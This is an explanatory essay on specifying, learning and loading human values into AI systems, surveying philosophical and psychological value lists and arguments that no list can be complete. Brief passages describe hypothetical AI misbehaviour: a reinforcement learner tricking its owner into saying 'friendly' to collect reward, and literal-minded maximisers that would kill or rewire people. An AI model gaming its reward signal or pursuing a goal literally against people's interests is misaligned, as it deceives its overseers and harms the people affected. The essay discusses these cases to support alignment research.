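# Why human values resist a complete list, and whether they can be inferred from the reasons behind norms

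## What it means to specify, learn and load values

Value specification, value learning and value loading are three tasks in making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act on human values. Specifying values means stating them, learning them means inferring them from evidence, and loading them means making a system act on them. Specifying values is hard. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, says that coding values directly into a machine is very challenging and warns that a mistake could do great harm. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, thinks our values are too complex to program explicitly.

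Communities have already made many laws, rules and customs, usually for reasons. The norm-based approach would give these to a machine, have it work out what each one is for, and have it infer from those purposes what people value. Nobody would then need to write the values down one by one.

### Values, norms and the reasons behind norms

A value is something a person or community cares about and treats as a reason for action, such as honesty or safety. A norm is a law, rule or shared expectation about what people should or should not do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on fitting AI systems and institutions to what people value, uses both terms in nearly the same way.

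Suppose a library bans phone calls because its readers value quiet. The ban is a norm, and quiet is the reason for it. Two friends who chat loudly across a table don't break the ban, but they disturb other readers. A deaf reader who makes a video call in sign language breaks the ban but disturbs nobody. Someone who knows only the ban will misjudge both cases, while someone who knows the reason for it will judge them correctly and may never need to read the rule.

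*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American property law, which traditionally gave a landowner control of the land and of everything above it, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". After the aeroplane was invented, applying that rule literally would have exposed every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made intuitive sense because the narrower idea of ownership took little from landowners and made a new kind of travel possible. A machine that had recorded only that people want ownership to extend upwards without limit, and not why, could not have judged that the rule should be narrowed.

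Values also differ from preferences because of the reasons behind them. Economists use "preference" to mean a ranking of options. Edelman and colleagues object that such a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it and mixes values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. A person who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the motive is ambition or fear of what others will think. Sotala gives the example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. The addict's choices show the first desire far better than the second, though the second may be a better guide to what the addict values.

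A norm can have a chain of reasons behind it, so "the reason" for it can be ambiguous. Petersen explains that philosophers distinguish instrumental values, which serve some further end, from final values, which people hold for their own sake. We may want money for a holiday, the holiday in order to relax, and relaxation in order to feel good, but we have no further reason for wanting to feel good. The library's ban serves quiet, and quiet serves reading, so "the reason for the ban" could mean either. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it would if the library opened a room for people who read better with music on, because the music would help them read but break the quiet.

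In what follows, "norm" means a rule such as the one on a library's sign, as distinct from the quiet that the rule protects. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers test the moral reasoning of language models, also separate values from norms, but by "norm" they mean a moral principle that turns values into a judgment about a particular case. They point out that people who care about harm can still reach quite different verdicts. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Their distinction therefore concerns the gap between having a value and knowing what to do, rather than the gap between a rule and the value it protects.

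### Three tasks

Suppose the library buys a machine attendant and wants it to look after the readers' quiet.

Value specification means stating explicitly, in words or code, what the attendant should care about. The attendant will lack any value the staff leave out. For example, the staff might set a noise limit in decibels. They would then have to add exceptions for a fire alarm and presumably for a shouted warning, and decide how much quiet to give up so that a school class can visit.

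Value learning means having the attendant infer what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, judgments, texts or norms. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares it with teaching a computer to recognise cats. Writing a formal test for whether a video contains a cat is difficult if not impossible, yet programmers can train a system on examples until it recognises cats. Values might be taught indirectly in the same way.

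Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Dewey's agent does not start with one such function. It has a pool of candidates, as the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Value Learning* (an entry in an online forum's reference wiki) sets out, and each candidate has a probability that depends on what the agent has observed so far. The agent then weighs its actions by their expected value across the whole pool. In simplified notation, with *a* for an action and *h* for the history of observations:

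V(a) = P(U₁ | h) × U₁(a) + P(U₂ | h) × U₂(a) + …

Invented numbers can illustrate this in the library example. Under the first candidate, U₁, only noise matters, so letting a loud conversation continue scores −10 and letting someone text in silence scores 0. Under U₂, only phone use matters, so the conversation scores 0 and the texting −10. If the evidence so far makes U₁ 90% probable and U₂ 10%, tolerating the conversation has an expected score of −9 and tolerating the texting −1, so the attendant should deal with the conversation first. If it then sees a librarian hush the talkers and ignore the person texting, the probability of U₁ goes up.

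A value learner treats human reactions as clues, whereas the simplest kind of reinforcement learner learns to collect as much of a reward signal as it can. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's notes on a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, and would then gain by tricking the owner into repeating it. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about something else, so a trick would only make the evidence worse. The norm-based approach treats laws and customs as evidence in the same way. The attendant is meant to treat the ban on calls as a clue to what readers care about, so it gains nothing by having the sign taken down.

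Value loading means getting a system to act on values, which takes more than having it know them. People who take phone calls in a library, for example, usually know why the library forbids it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces the point to David Hume, who in 1739 noticed that writers slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. On this view, a machine's goals contain information that its picture of the world does not supply. A machine that knows the library's readers want quiet could use that fact to protect them or to annoy them.

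The difficulty of loading values is disputed. Soares holds that even a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended would not have to do it, and that they must build it to pursue their intentions. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, finds it hard to see what technical obstacle would remain once a machine understood human morality. Even if Davis is right that loading would then be easy, understanding morality would still be different from acting on it.

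### Where the terms come from

The distinction between specifying, learning and loading values is older than those terms. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky split the design of a benevolent machine, which he called a Friendly AI, into three problems. Content means building a machine that makes a given decision correctly, acquisition means building one that can learn Friendliness, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. These correspond fairly well to specification, learning and loading, except that structure concerns the wish to learn and loading concerns the values themselves. Yudkowsky disliked endless lists of prohibitions. He thought programmers might not need a formal theory of good conduct if they answered the machine's questions about particular cases and the machine could also ask for the reasons behind their answers. This resembles the norm-based approach,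 except that the machine learns from programmers instead of laws. He stressed that it only might work, because a machine with no strong initial ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

The term "value loading" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 20* summarizes the problem as how to cause an AI to pursue your goals. Writing the values out by hand is one of several methods, and value learning is another. Bostrom therefore uses the term broadly, to include both specifying values and learning them.

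Other authors divide specifying, learning and loading differently. Sotala defines the value learning problem as building systems that first learn human values and then act in accordance with them, which makes loading part of learning. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise calls for an agent that learns its operators' preferences and acts on them, but under the heading "Value Specification". In an earlier edition, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the corresponding section was titled "The Value Learning Problem". *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) has only two parts, specifying what behaviour is desirable and steering systems to comply, with no separate place for learning. A claim that a method solves value learning can therefore mean either that a machine finds out what people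 value or that it also behaves accordingly.

The tasks also don't have to come in a fixed order. One method in Bostrom's book gives a machine temporary goals while it learns about the world, then replaces them with the intended goals once it has the concepts to understand them. In a learner like Dewey's, the loading has to come first. Petersen illustrates this with Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns, its goal stays the same and only its beliefs about the envelope's contents change. A norm-based machine built this way would aim from the start at whatever values lie behind our norms, and would study law and custom to find out what those values are.

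### The norm-based approach in seven steps

The norm-based approach draws on work by Edelman and colleagues, who argue that models which include the justifications behind values can guide decisions in situations nobody had in mind when stating those values. It also draws on proposals to learn values from law, such as *Law Informs Code* (2022) and *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023). The argument below is a reconstruction of what someone has to believe to expect the approach to succeed. Authors sympathetic to the approach might reject or reword a step.

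1. No explicit list of human values can be completed. One ground for this is the complexity of value, the thesis that no short description captures what humans care about.
2. Norms have reasons, and people or machines can identify them. Somebody who asks the library's staff, or watches which noises draw complaints, can discover that the ban on calls is there for the sake of quiet.
3. There is a method that leads from those reasons to values. It has to turn the purposes of many separate rules into an account of what the readers care about, including how much quiet matters to them when it competes with something else.
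4. Norms are a fair record of what people value. The library's rules protect what its readers care about, and do not merely suit whoever drew them up.
5. The evidence singles out one set of values closely enough. A love of quiet and a dislike of telephones could both explain a ban on calls. Taken together, the norms and whatever else the machine observes must narrow such alternatives until the ones left over agree on nearly everything of importance.
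6. The inferred values hold where no norm foresaw the case. When a reader brings in a device that no rule mentions, concern for quiet still gives the right answer.
7. A system that has inferred these values will act on them.

If all seven hold, a machine can come to respect human values although nobody has ever listed them.

Each step can fail even if the others succeed. If developers could write a complete list of values, inferring them from norms would be convenient but unnecessary. If a library's rules reflect only its director's tastes, even a flawless inference from them yields only those tastes. An attendant may understand perfectly that readers want quiet and still play music. Two of the steps are also matters of degree, because how fair is "fair" and how close is "closely enough" depend on what the machine is in charge of. An attendant that slightly misjudges how much quiet people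 want is a nuisance, but a system that runs a hospital could kill someone by slightly misjudging how much risk patients will accept.

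## Lists of human values and what they leave out

The norm-based approach starts from the claim that nobody can complete an explicit list of human values. Philosophers and psychologists have nonetheless drawn up many lists, some with fewer than ten entries and one with more than three thousand.

### Lists that philosophers made by reflection

Frankena's *Ethics* (1973), a textbook that writers on AI still quote, lists the things that philosophers had proposed as final values, or goods in themselves. The eighteen-line list begins with life, consciousness and activity, and includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, justice, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. Like Plato and G. E. Moore before him, Frankena asked whether it would be rational to desire each candidate for its own sake. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment,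 presents the items as things that many cultures seem to value. This overstates how broad the list's basis is, because Frankena did not survey anyone.

Frankena admitted that his items overlap and that the list could include others. He did not list religious experiences separately because they presuppose that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) calls the list one of the most comprehensive anyone has suggested, but notes that it conspicuously omits the value many people now see in wilderness and animal species.

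Frankena kept every item on the list but changed what some of them meant. He argued that knowing truths is good, but that truth is not good in itself, since there may be truths that nobody knows. Other philosophers mostly shortened the list, and some ranked its items. W. D. Ross, for example, left out beauty and ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. Frankena doubted that any fixed ranking could hold for everyone.

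*What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) also lists seven "prima facie" duties, considerations that count for or against an act but that stronger ones can outweigh. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, you should break the promise, though it still counts for something. The duties are: to keep promises (including an implicit promise not to lie), to make up for past wrongs, to return favours, to see that people get the happiness they deserve, to do good, to improve oneself, and not to injure others. Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality".

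Ross treated the moral beliefs of thoughtful, well-educated people as evidence, much as a scientist treats observations. Later readers have shortened his list too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) credits him with five basic duties, with no separate entries for justice and self-improvement. Ross derived many other duties from the basic ones. For instance, he thought we should obey the law out of gratitude for its benefits, because we implicitly promise to by staying in a country, and because the law does good.

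### Lists that researchers tested on people and cultures

For a study published in 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked teachers and students in 20 countries to rate 56 items, such as "social justice" and "an exciting life", by how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. He had worked out in advance which values people would need to survive and live together, and he checked whether the ratings clustered as he expected. He settled on ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. He had considered spirituality as an eleventh but dropped it because its meaning varied too much between cultures.

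In 2012 Schwartz and his colleagues divided the ten values into 19 and tested the new version on about 6,000 people in ten countries. They split security, for example, into personal security and the security of society. Schwartz pictures values as a continuous circle, in which neighbouring values go together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Researchers can divide the circle into as many values as they find useful, so he and his colleagues did not think the original ten were wrong.

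Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed moral foundations theory by comparing what anthropologists and evolutionary theorists had written about morality. They arrived at five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then built a questionnaire, and in 2011 they reported the answers of more than 34,000 online volunteers. Liberty was added later. In 2023 a team led by Mohammad Atari revised the questionnaire using data from 25 populations and arrived at a different set of six foundations, which split fairness into equality and proportionality and did not include liberty as a separate foundation.

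The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks that moral rules exist to solve problems of cooperation, so there should be as many kinds of morality as kinds of cooperation. He took seven from evolutionary game theory: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about these seven kinds of behaviour. They found 962, and in 961 people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration because it showed that the thief feared no one.

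That is strong evidence that people nearly everywhere approve of these seven things, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the researchers looked only for the behaviour the theory predicted. Curry speaks of "at least" seven. He and other colleagues later proposed that the seven combine in pairs to make 21 values that are more complex, including friendship, patriotism and queuing.

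### Counting the values in AI conversations

In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied which values appear in the answers of the company's chatbot, Claude, without fixing a list in advance. From 700,000 conversations held during one week in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgment than on fact. A Claude model then gave short names to the considerations that seemed to shape each answer. For example, if a user complained that a job did not match the role they had expected and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".

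This produced 3,307 values. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8% of the time. Three-quarters of the values, including "filial piety" and "architectural clarity", each appeared less than 0.04% of the time. Huang and colleagues found equivalents in their collection for all of Schwartz's values and for all 36 on an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. But few of the human lists they examined had anything like "logical coherence".

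The count is limited as a list of human values because it mainly records how an assistant behaves. Its most common entries are helpfulness and professionalism. Huang and colleagues also collected 2,483 values that users stated outright, but what people tell a chatbot while asking for help is a narrow sample of what they care about. They warn that a Claude model may be biased toward finding helpfulness in Claude's answers.

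A year later, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. Claude marked which of these appeared in 309,815 newer conversations in 20 languages. The researchers then derived four scales from values that tended to occur together, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. But The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that the four scales explain only about 15% of the variation left after the researchers allowed for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Some of the rest is presumably noise in the labelling, but the scales still lose much of what the 339 values capture.

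The number of values seems to depend largely on how finely someone divides them. Huang and colleagues found that "autonomy" means different things for a patient, a student and a team at work, which someone could fairly count as one value or as three. A short list hides these differences, but including them all soon makes the list too long to use.

### Four ways a list can fall short

A list of human values can fail because it omits a value, leaves a value's meaning unclear, lacks relative weights for the values, or lacks the conditions under which a value applies.

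Suppose a doctor has just seen scans showing that a man's cancer has spread. Most patients with scans like his die within a year. He is alone and frightened, and he asks her whether he will be all right. She has to decide how much to tell him.

Ross's list includes an implicit promise not to lie, a duty to do good and a duty not to injure, but it omits the patient's right to decide how much he hears. If the doctor goes by the list alone, she might tell him everything or nothing, without thinking to ask what he wants to know. This kind of gap is hard to notice because the listed duties still produce an answer.

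A list of values that includes happiness still needs to include choice, even though patients are usually happier when they have a say. As Arbital's entry points out, giving people a little more freedom often makes them happier, but an agent that cared only about happiness would drop freedom as soon as it found a better way to make people happy. An agent with happiness but not choice on its list would tell a patient a comforting lie if the lie pleased the patient more than a choice would.

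**An unclear meaning.** Suppose the list contains honesty, kindness and the patient's own say. The doctor could tell him, "There are treatments we can try." That is true, but he may well conclude that he is going to recover, so it is unclear whether saying it is honest. Ross thought that people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to use language to convey their real opinions, which seems to rule the sentence out. But that promise doesn't settle whether she may keep quiet about the year. The patient's say is also unclear, since it could mean a right to hear the truth or a right not to hear it.

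The same problem affects lists that researchers have tested on thousands of people. Kierans and colleagues point out that equality, proportionality and fair procedure all fall under "fairness" in moral foundations theory, though they can lead to opposite verdicts about who should get what. Atari's team removed part of this ambiguity by splitting "fairness" in two. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, "authenticity" was the value users stated most often, and it came up most in requests for marketing copy, fiction and career materials. Many of those users probably wanted a text that sounded genuine, which is different from wanting to live authentically.

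**Missing weights.** Suppose everyone agrees that honesty rules out the misleading sentence and that kindness means not adding to the man's fear. The doctor still needs to know how much fear telling the truth can justify. Ross suggested, as a rough guide, that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to do good, and that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good. But frightening the patient may injure him, and Ross regarded a lie as an injury too, so the duty not to injure can weigh against both telling the truth and lying. He held that no principle settles such conflicts, and that we can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. Frankena likewise thought that satisfactions differ too much in kind for anyone to add them up on a single scale.

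Schwartz's ratings measure how important each value is to a patient, but the doctor needs to know how much of one value he would give up for another. A patient who rates honesty six out of seven and peace of mind five has told her that he cares about both, and slightly more about honesty. She can't work out from this whether hearing the prognosis tonight is worth a sleepless night to him, because that depends on how much of each value is at stake.

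**Missing conditions.** Weights determine how much an item counts once it applies, but she also has to know whether it applies. If the man must decide by morning whether to have an operation, he needs the prognosis to choose. If he is half sedated, he can't take it in, and telling him now would do little to help him choose. If he has asked for his son to be there when the results come, telling him alone would go against his wishes. If a specialist has yet to confirm what the scans show, the honest answer is that she doesn't know. The list and its weights could be the same in all these cases, but what she should tell him is different.

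A machine would have to pick out such facts for itself. Kierans and colleagues argue that there is no general method for this, and that researchers who test the moral reasoning of language models usually decide beforehand which features of a situation matter. They also cite an experiment by Nunes and colleagues (2024), who gave language models the moral foundations questionnaire, which asks about values in general terms, and short stories about people who violate those values. The models' answers were consistent within each test but conflicted between the two. The values these models endorsed in the abstract therefore did not reliably predict how they would judge a particular case.

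The four gaps overlap. Defining honesty as telling people what they have asked to know makes a condition part of the meaning, and an item that doesn't apply can be described as having a weight of zero. The distinctions are still useful because filling one gap can leave the others open or make them larger. For instance, adding the patient's say to the list created another term to define and another weight to set.

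### What the lists were made for

Some of these gaps are reasonable given what each list was for. Schwartz wanted to compare how much weight different people and societies give to the same values, so his list could not fix the weights. Moral foundations theory is also descriptive. Haidt and his colleagues used it to study why political opponents find each other's moral views so hard to understand, so they needed to know which concerns people respond to, but not what anyone should do about them. Curry was testing a theory about where morality comes from. Rare labels in the count of Claude's values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped Huang and colleagues find conversations in which users might have got round Claude's safeguards.

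Frankena and Ross wrote for readers who would bring their own judgment. Frankena wanted to allow for the fact that some people need more security and others more adventure. Ross's list can remind the doctor that if she decides to hold something back, the patient still has a claim to the truth. She can make good use of an incomplete list because she already has a fair idea of what honesty is, can see that the patient is afraid, and can ask him what he wants to know.

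Someone who gives a machine the list as instructions can't assume it will supply all this. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* (2019), thought that most psychological theories of value were too informal to use in AI safety without adaptation. Language models have since made one part of the problem easier, because they can apply words like "honesty" to ordinary cases much as people do, as the reviewers' verdict on Claude's labels suggests. Researchers now use Ross's and Schwartz's items to test them, as in the Deep Value Benchmark. But a model can recognise honesty in a conversation without knowing how much honesty this patient needs tonight. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values it should express, but Anthropic concedes that no document can anticipate every value that might come up, and it relies on Claude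 to use good judgment in applying the values the constitution does describe.

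## Arguments that no list of values can be complete

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have offered four arguments that more work would not close the gaps in these lists. The arguments rule out different kinds of list, and some also raise problems for a machine that learns values without one.

### Complexity of value

The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million letters that alternate between A and B have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because a program could reproduce it only by storing more or less the whole record. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but they have low complexity because a short program can calculate them.

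Arbital applies this measure to a machine that must do good without consulting people again after it is built. According to the complexity thesis, such a machine's goals would have to contain a lot of information. The first premise is that human values consist of many independent facts, so knowing some of them doesn't let anyone work out the rest. The second is that no simple principle generates those facts. If both premises are true, any goal short enough to fit on a page will miss much of what people care about.

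Arbital illustrates that these facts are independent with an imaginary conversation about worthwhile happiness. A designer asks a machine to produce it, and the machine suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The designer rules that out, so the machine suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a perfect simulation. The designer explains that relationships ought to be real, and the machine asks what a good relationship is. Each answer brings in something the earlier answers had not settled.

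The case against a simple principle rests partly on counting. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions that are 1,000 bytes long, about the length of a paragraph, but only 256⁹⁹⁰ that are 990 bytes long. So at most about one in 256¹⁰ (roughly a 1 followed by 24 zeros) has an equivalent that is even ten bytes shorter. Arbital's figure, fewer than 1 in 1,024, greatly understates how rare these are. If a description of human values is like most descriptions, nobody will find a much shorter equivalent.

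But the counting covers descriptions picked at random, whereas evolution and culture produced human values by a process that wasn't random in this sense, and a process with simple rules can have intricate results. Arbital concedes that a tiny program might, in principle, pick out something close to human values by re-running the evolution of intelligent life until a species like ours appeared. The program would need an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis therefore applies only to short descriptions that someone could acceptably use.

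Monists object that a single, simple principle accounts for everything worth having. For hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham, the principle is that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. On this view, Frankena's list is long because pleasure has many sources, and a machine could discover those sources by studying the world.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) test such principles by imagining a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that enforces whatever moral theory it is given, exactly as stated and throughout the universe. If the theory is hedonism, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each replaying the most pleasurable experience possible. If the genie must minimise human suffering, it kills everyone painlessly. If it must satisfy as many desires as possible, it might rewire people to want nothing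 except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm take our dislike of the pleasure-filled universe as a sign that we value things besides pleasure. They admit that they cannot test every moral theory this way.

A hedonist can answer that we should not trust the dislike. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and he expected them to refuse. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along and could now leave, and nearly half preferred to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in may therefore come from attachment to the life one already has.

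The hedonist can also say that people who want more than pleasure are mistaken about what is good. That is a serious position in ethics, but it doesn't shorten the list of what people care about. If people value friendship for its own sake, a list of human values must include it, even if they are wrong to value it that way. To shorten the list, a hedonist needs the psychological claim that nobody ultimately wants anything except pleasure, and the people who wanted to leave De Brigard's machine are evidence against that claim. Even a list with one item may be long once someone has defined the item. Petersen cites Bostrom's remark that philosophers can't agree on how to paraphrase happiness in other abstract words, let alone in terms a computer could use.

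A more promising reply for the monist, which Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggest, is that our values might become simpler if we thought about them for longer. Someone who could choose her own preferences might drop the craving for ice cream that evolution happened to give her, and many other preferences she has no reason to keep. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx claims that values have a generative structure, which also suggests that many of them could come from a smaller base. The complexity thesis could therefore be true of our present values but not of the ones we would hold on reflection.

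The practical conclusion may not depend on who is right. In the discussion below Arbital's entry, one reader observes that nobody is confident enough in any formula to commit to it irrevocably, and that nobody would be even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds. Even if some simple principle is correct, that doesn't help us much as long as we can't tell which one it is.

### Fragility of value

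Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a small omission from a list of values can do great harm, so even a long list may not be good enough. A mind with almost every human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over, might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another of Yudkowsky's imaginary minds wants the feelings that go with making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything or helped anybody. In a third example, which he is not sure is possible, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

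The argument behind these examples runs roughly as follows.

1. A sufficiently powerful agent arranges the world to suit its goal as well as possible, and gives up anything the goal omits whenever doing so helps.
2. Some values are so important to the rest that a future without them has almost no worth, however well it does in other respects.
3. A value that the agent's goal omits will not come back by itself.
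4. Leaving out a single value of this kind can therefore ruin the future.

Yudkowsky defends the third premise against the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored. He argues that an efficient agent explores only while exploring is likely to turn up something better, then sticks with the best thing it has found. Humans want some novelty for its own sake, which he regards as a peculiarity of how we evolved. The agent also would not notice that its goal was wrong, because it would judge the goal by that same goal.

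His essay *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities that would be worst to lose, but he does not say that every omission is fatal.

A small calculation shows why the second premise matters. Suppose an agent can divide 100 units of effort between making life pleasant and making it varied, and the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is 50 and 50, which gives a value of 2,500. An agent whose goal omits variety puts all 100 units into pleasantness, which gives a value of zero. If the two amounts were added instead, every division would give 100, and the omission would do no harm. The harm from an omission therefore depends on how the values combine, and in Yudkowsky's examples multiplying seems closer to the truth.

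An agent in the same example might include variety but give it too little weight, dividing its effort 60 to 40. The result is worth 2,400, or 96% of the best. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, bases her reply on this difference between leaving a value out and giving it too little weight. She agrees that setting a value to zero can be disastrous, but thinks this is the wrong error to worry about when a system learns from a lot of data. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but programs that have learned to generate faces from photographs almost never do. She thinks forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake that someone would make when writing down human values from memory.

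Grace adds that human values are better pictured as a region than as a point. People's values differ even after reflection, and reflection could lead the same person to several different sets of values. A machine whose values fell somewhere in that region would be no worse on average than a stranger with the same power.

This reply depends on how large the agent's errors can be. Suppose an agent misjudges the worth of each outcome by at most *e*, and chooses outcome B when A is truly the best. The agent must rate B at least as highly as A, but it may have overrated B by *e* and underrated A by *e*, so B can be worse than A by at most 2*e*. Approximate values are therefore safe if the error is small for every outcome the agent might bring about. An agent whose goal leaves out boredom would judge a good dinner almost correctly but be enormously wrong about the worth of having that same dinner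 for ever. Evidence from ordinary life includes many good dinners but none repeated for ever, so a learner could pass every test and still have a large error on outcomes that nobody had tested.

This is why the agent's strength matters. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two are alike in most ways, including how they think, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians would empty it. A weaker agent, or one that doesn't search for strange new ways to reach its goal, stays among outcomes where a small error in its values has only a small effect. Grace expects many systems to be limited in these ways. No physical machine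 can maximise a goal perfectly, since the computation is intractable, and if maximisers cause expensive side effects, buyers will have a reason to prefer something milder.

The two sides also measure ruin differently. Grace asks whether a machine's values would lead to something worse than we should expect from other people. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures futures on a scale from extinction to the best that could happen, and asks how hard it is to get most of the way up. On the view it calls "no easy eutopia", many futures that seem wonderful would score so low that a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of one of them. Forethought grants that this isn't intuitively obvious. A person can accept this view and still agree with Grace that slightly wrong values would give us a good future.

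### Uncodifiability

According to *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, an article on medical ethics, no one can fully state how moral properties depend on non-moral ones. For example, whether an act is cruel depends on what somebody did, to whom and why, but no formula based on those facts can correctly identify cruelty in every case.

The best-known source of this idea is John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell rejects the view that a moral outlook consists of principles that a person applies to cases. He argues that someone who tried to turn her own outlook into a code, however carefully, would sooner or later meet a case in which following it mechanically struck her as wrong. This would be because the code had never fully captured her outlook, not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

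Jonathan Dancy gives a reason to expect this to keep happening. He is a particularist, so he thinks moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of principles. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I learn that you stole it from a library, Dancy thinks I no longer have any reason to return it to you, not even a weaker one. Ross's duties always count in the same direction, whereas Dancy thinks the same feature can count in favour of one thing and against another. An audience's pleasure counts in favour of a concert, but a crowd's pleasure at a hanging makes the hanging worse.

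The argument has three premises. First, what a feature contributes to a case can depend on the case's other features. Second, there is no limit to the features that could change this contribution. Third, people of good judgment still get many new cases right. If all three are true, what these people know can't be a finite set of principles.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, can accept the first premise. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts as a reason. "Return what you borrowed to the lender, unless the lender stole it" is still a principle. If the exceptions seem endless, a principle can refer to them without listing them. For example, the fact that an act would give someone pleasure is a reason to do it, unless something else about the situation explains why it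 isn't.

Such a clause saves the principle but is little use as an instruction, because a machine would already have to know what sorts of thing cancel a reason, which is what we had hoped it would learn from the principle. Medical ethics has had the same problem. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based an influential approach on four general principles, including respect for a patient's autonomy. The principles were too vague to decide cases, so ethicists began to "specify" them by adding who must do what and when. "Respect autonomy" might become "ask patients how much they want to know before giving a prognosis". That rule then needs exceptions for a patient who is half sedated and for one who must decide about an operation by morning.

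The generalists' best objection is to the second premise. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that we learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. They conclude that there must be some pattern we have picked up. McKeever and Ridge likewise think that finite minds could not be wise about morality if the exceptions had no limit. This seems to answer the most sweeping form of the particularist's argument, since a person's whole moral competence fits inside one brain. Still, it might be impossible for anyone to write the pattern out in sentences, just as people reliably recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

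McDowell takes a further argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein that would apply even to a finished code. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing he is continuing in the same way. The teacher can offer another rule to explain the first, but the pupil could misunderstand that one too. We agree about how to continue because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and we don't get that sense from a rule. If following a rule for adding two depends on this shared sense, following a rule about kindness presumably does too.

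Brad Hooker objects to particularism on practical grounds. Suppose a neighbour asks you to help with her harvest now and promises to help with yours later. If all you know about her is that she recognises no moral principles, you can't tell what she might accept as a reason to break her promise. Principles make people predictable. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Hooker's point is a reason to write some principles for machines even if no set of them is complete.

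### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists know the problem of unforeseen cases from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a machine's reward function, which scores every action in every situation, with what economists call a complete contingent contract. Such a contract would fix what a person receives for every action in every possible circumstance. If anyone could write and enforce one, an employee would have no reason to do anything but what the employer wanted.

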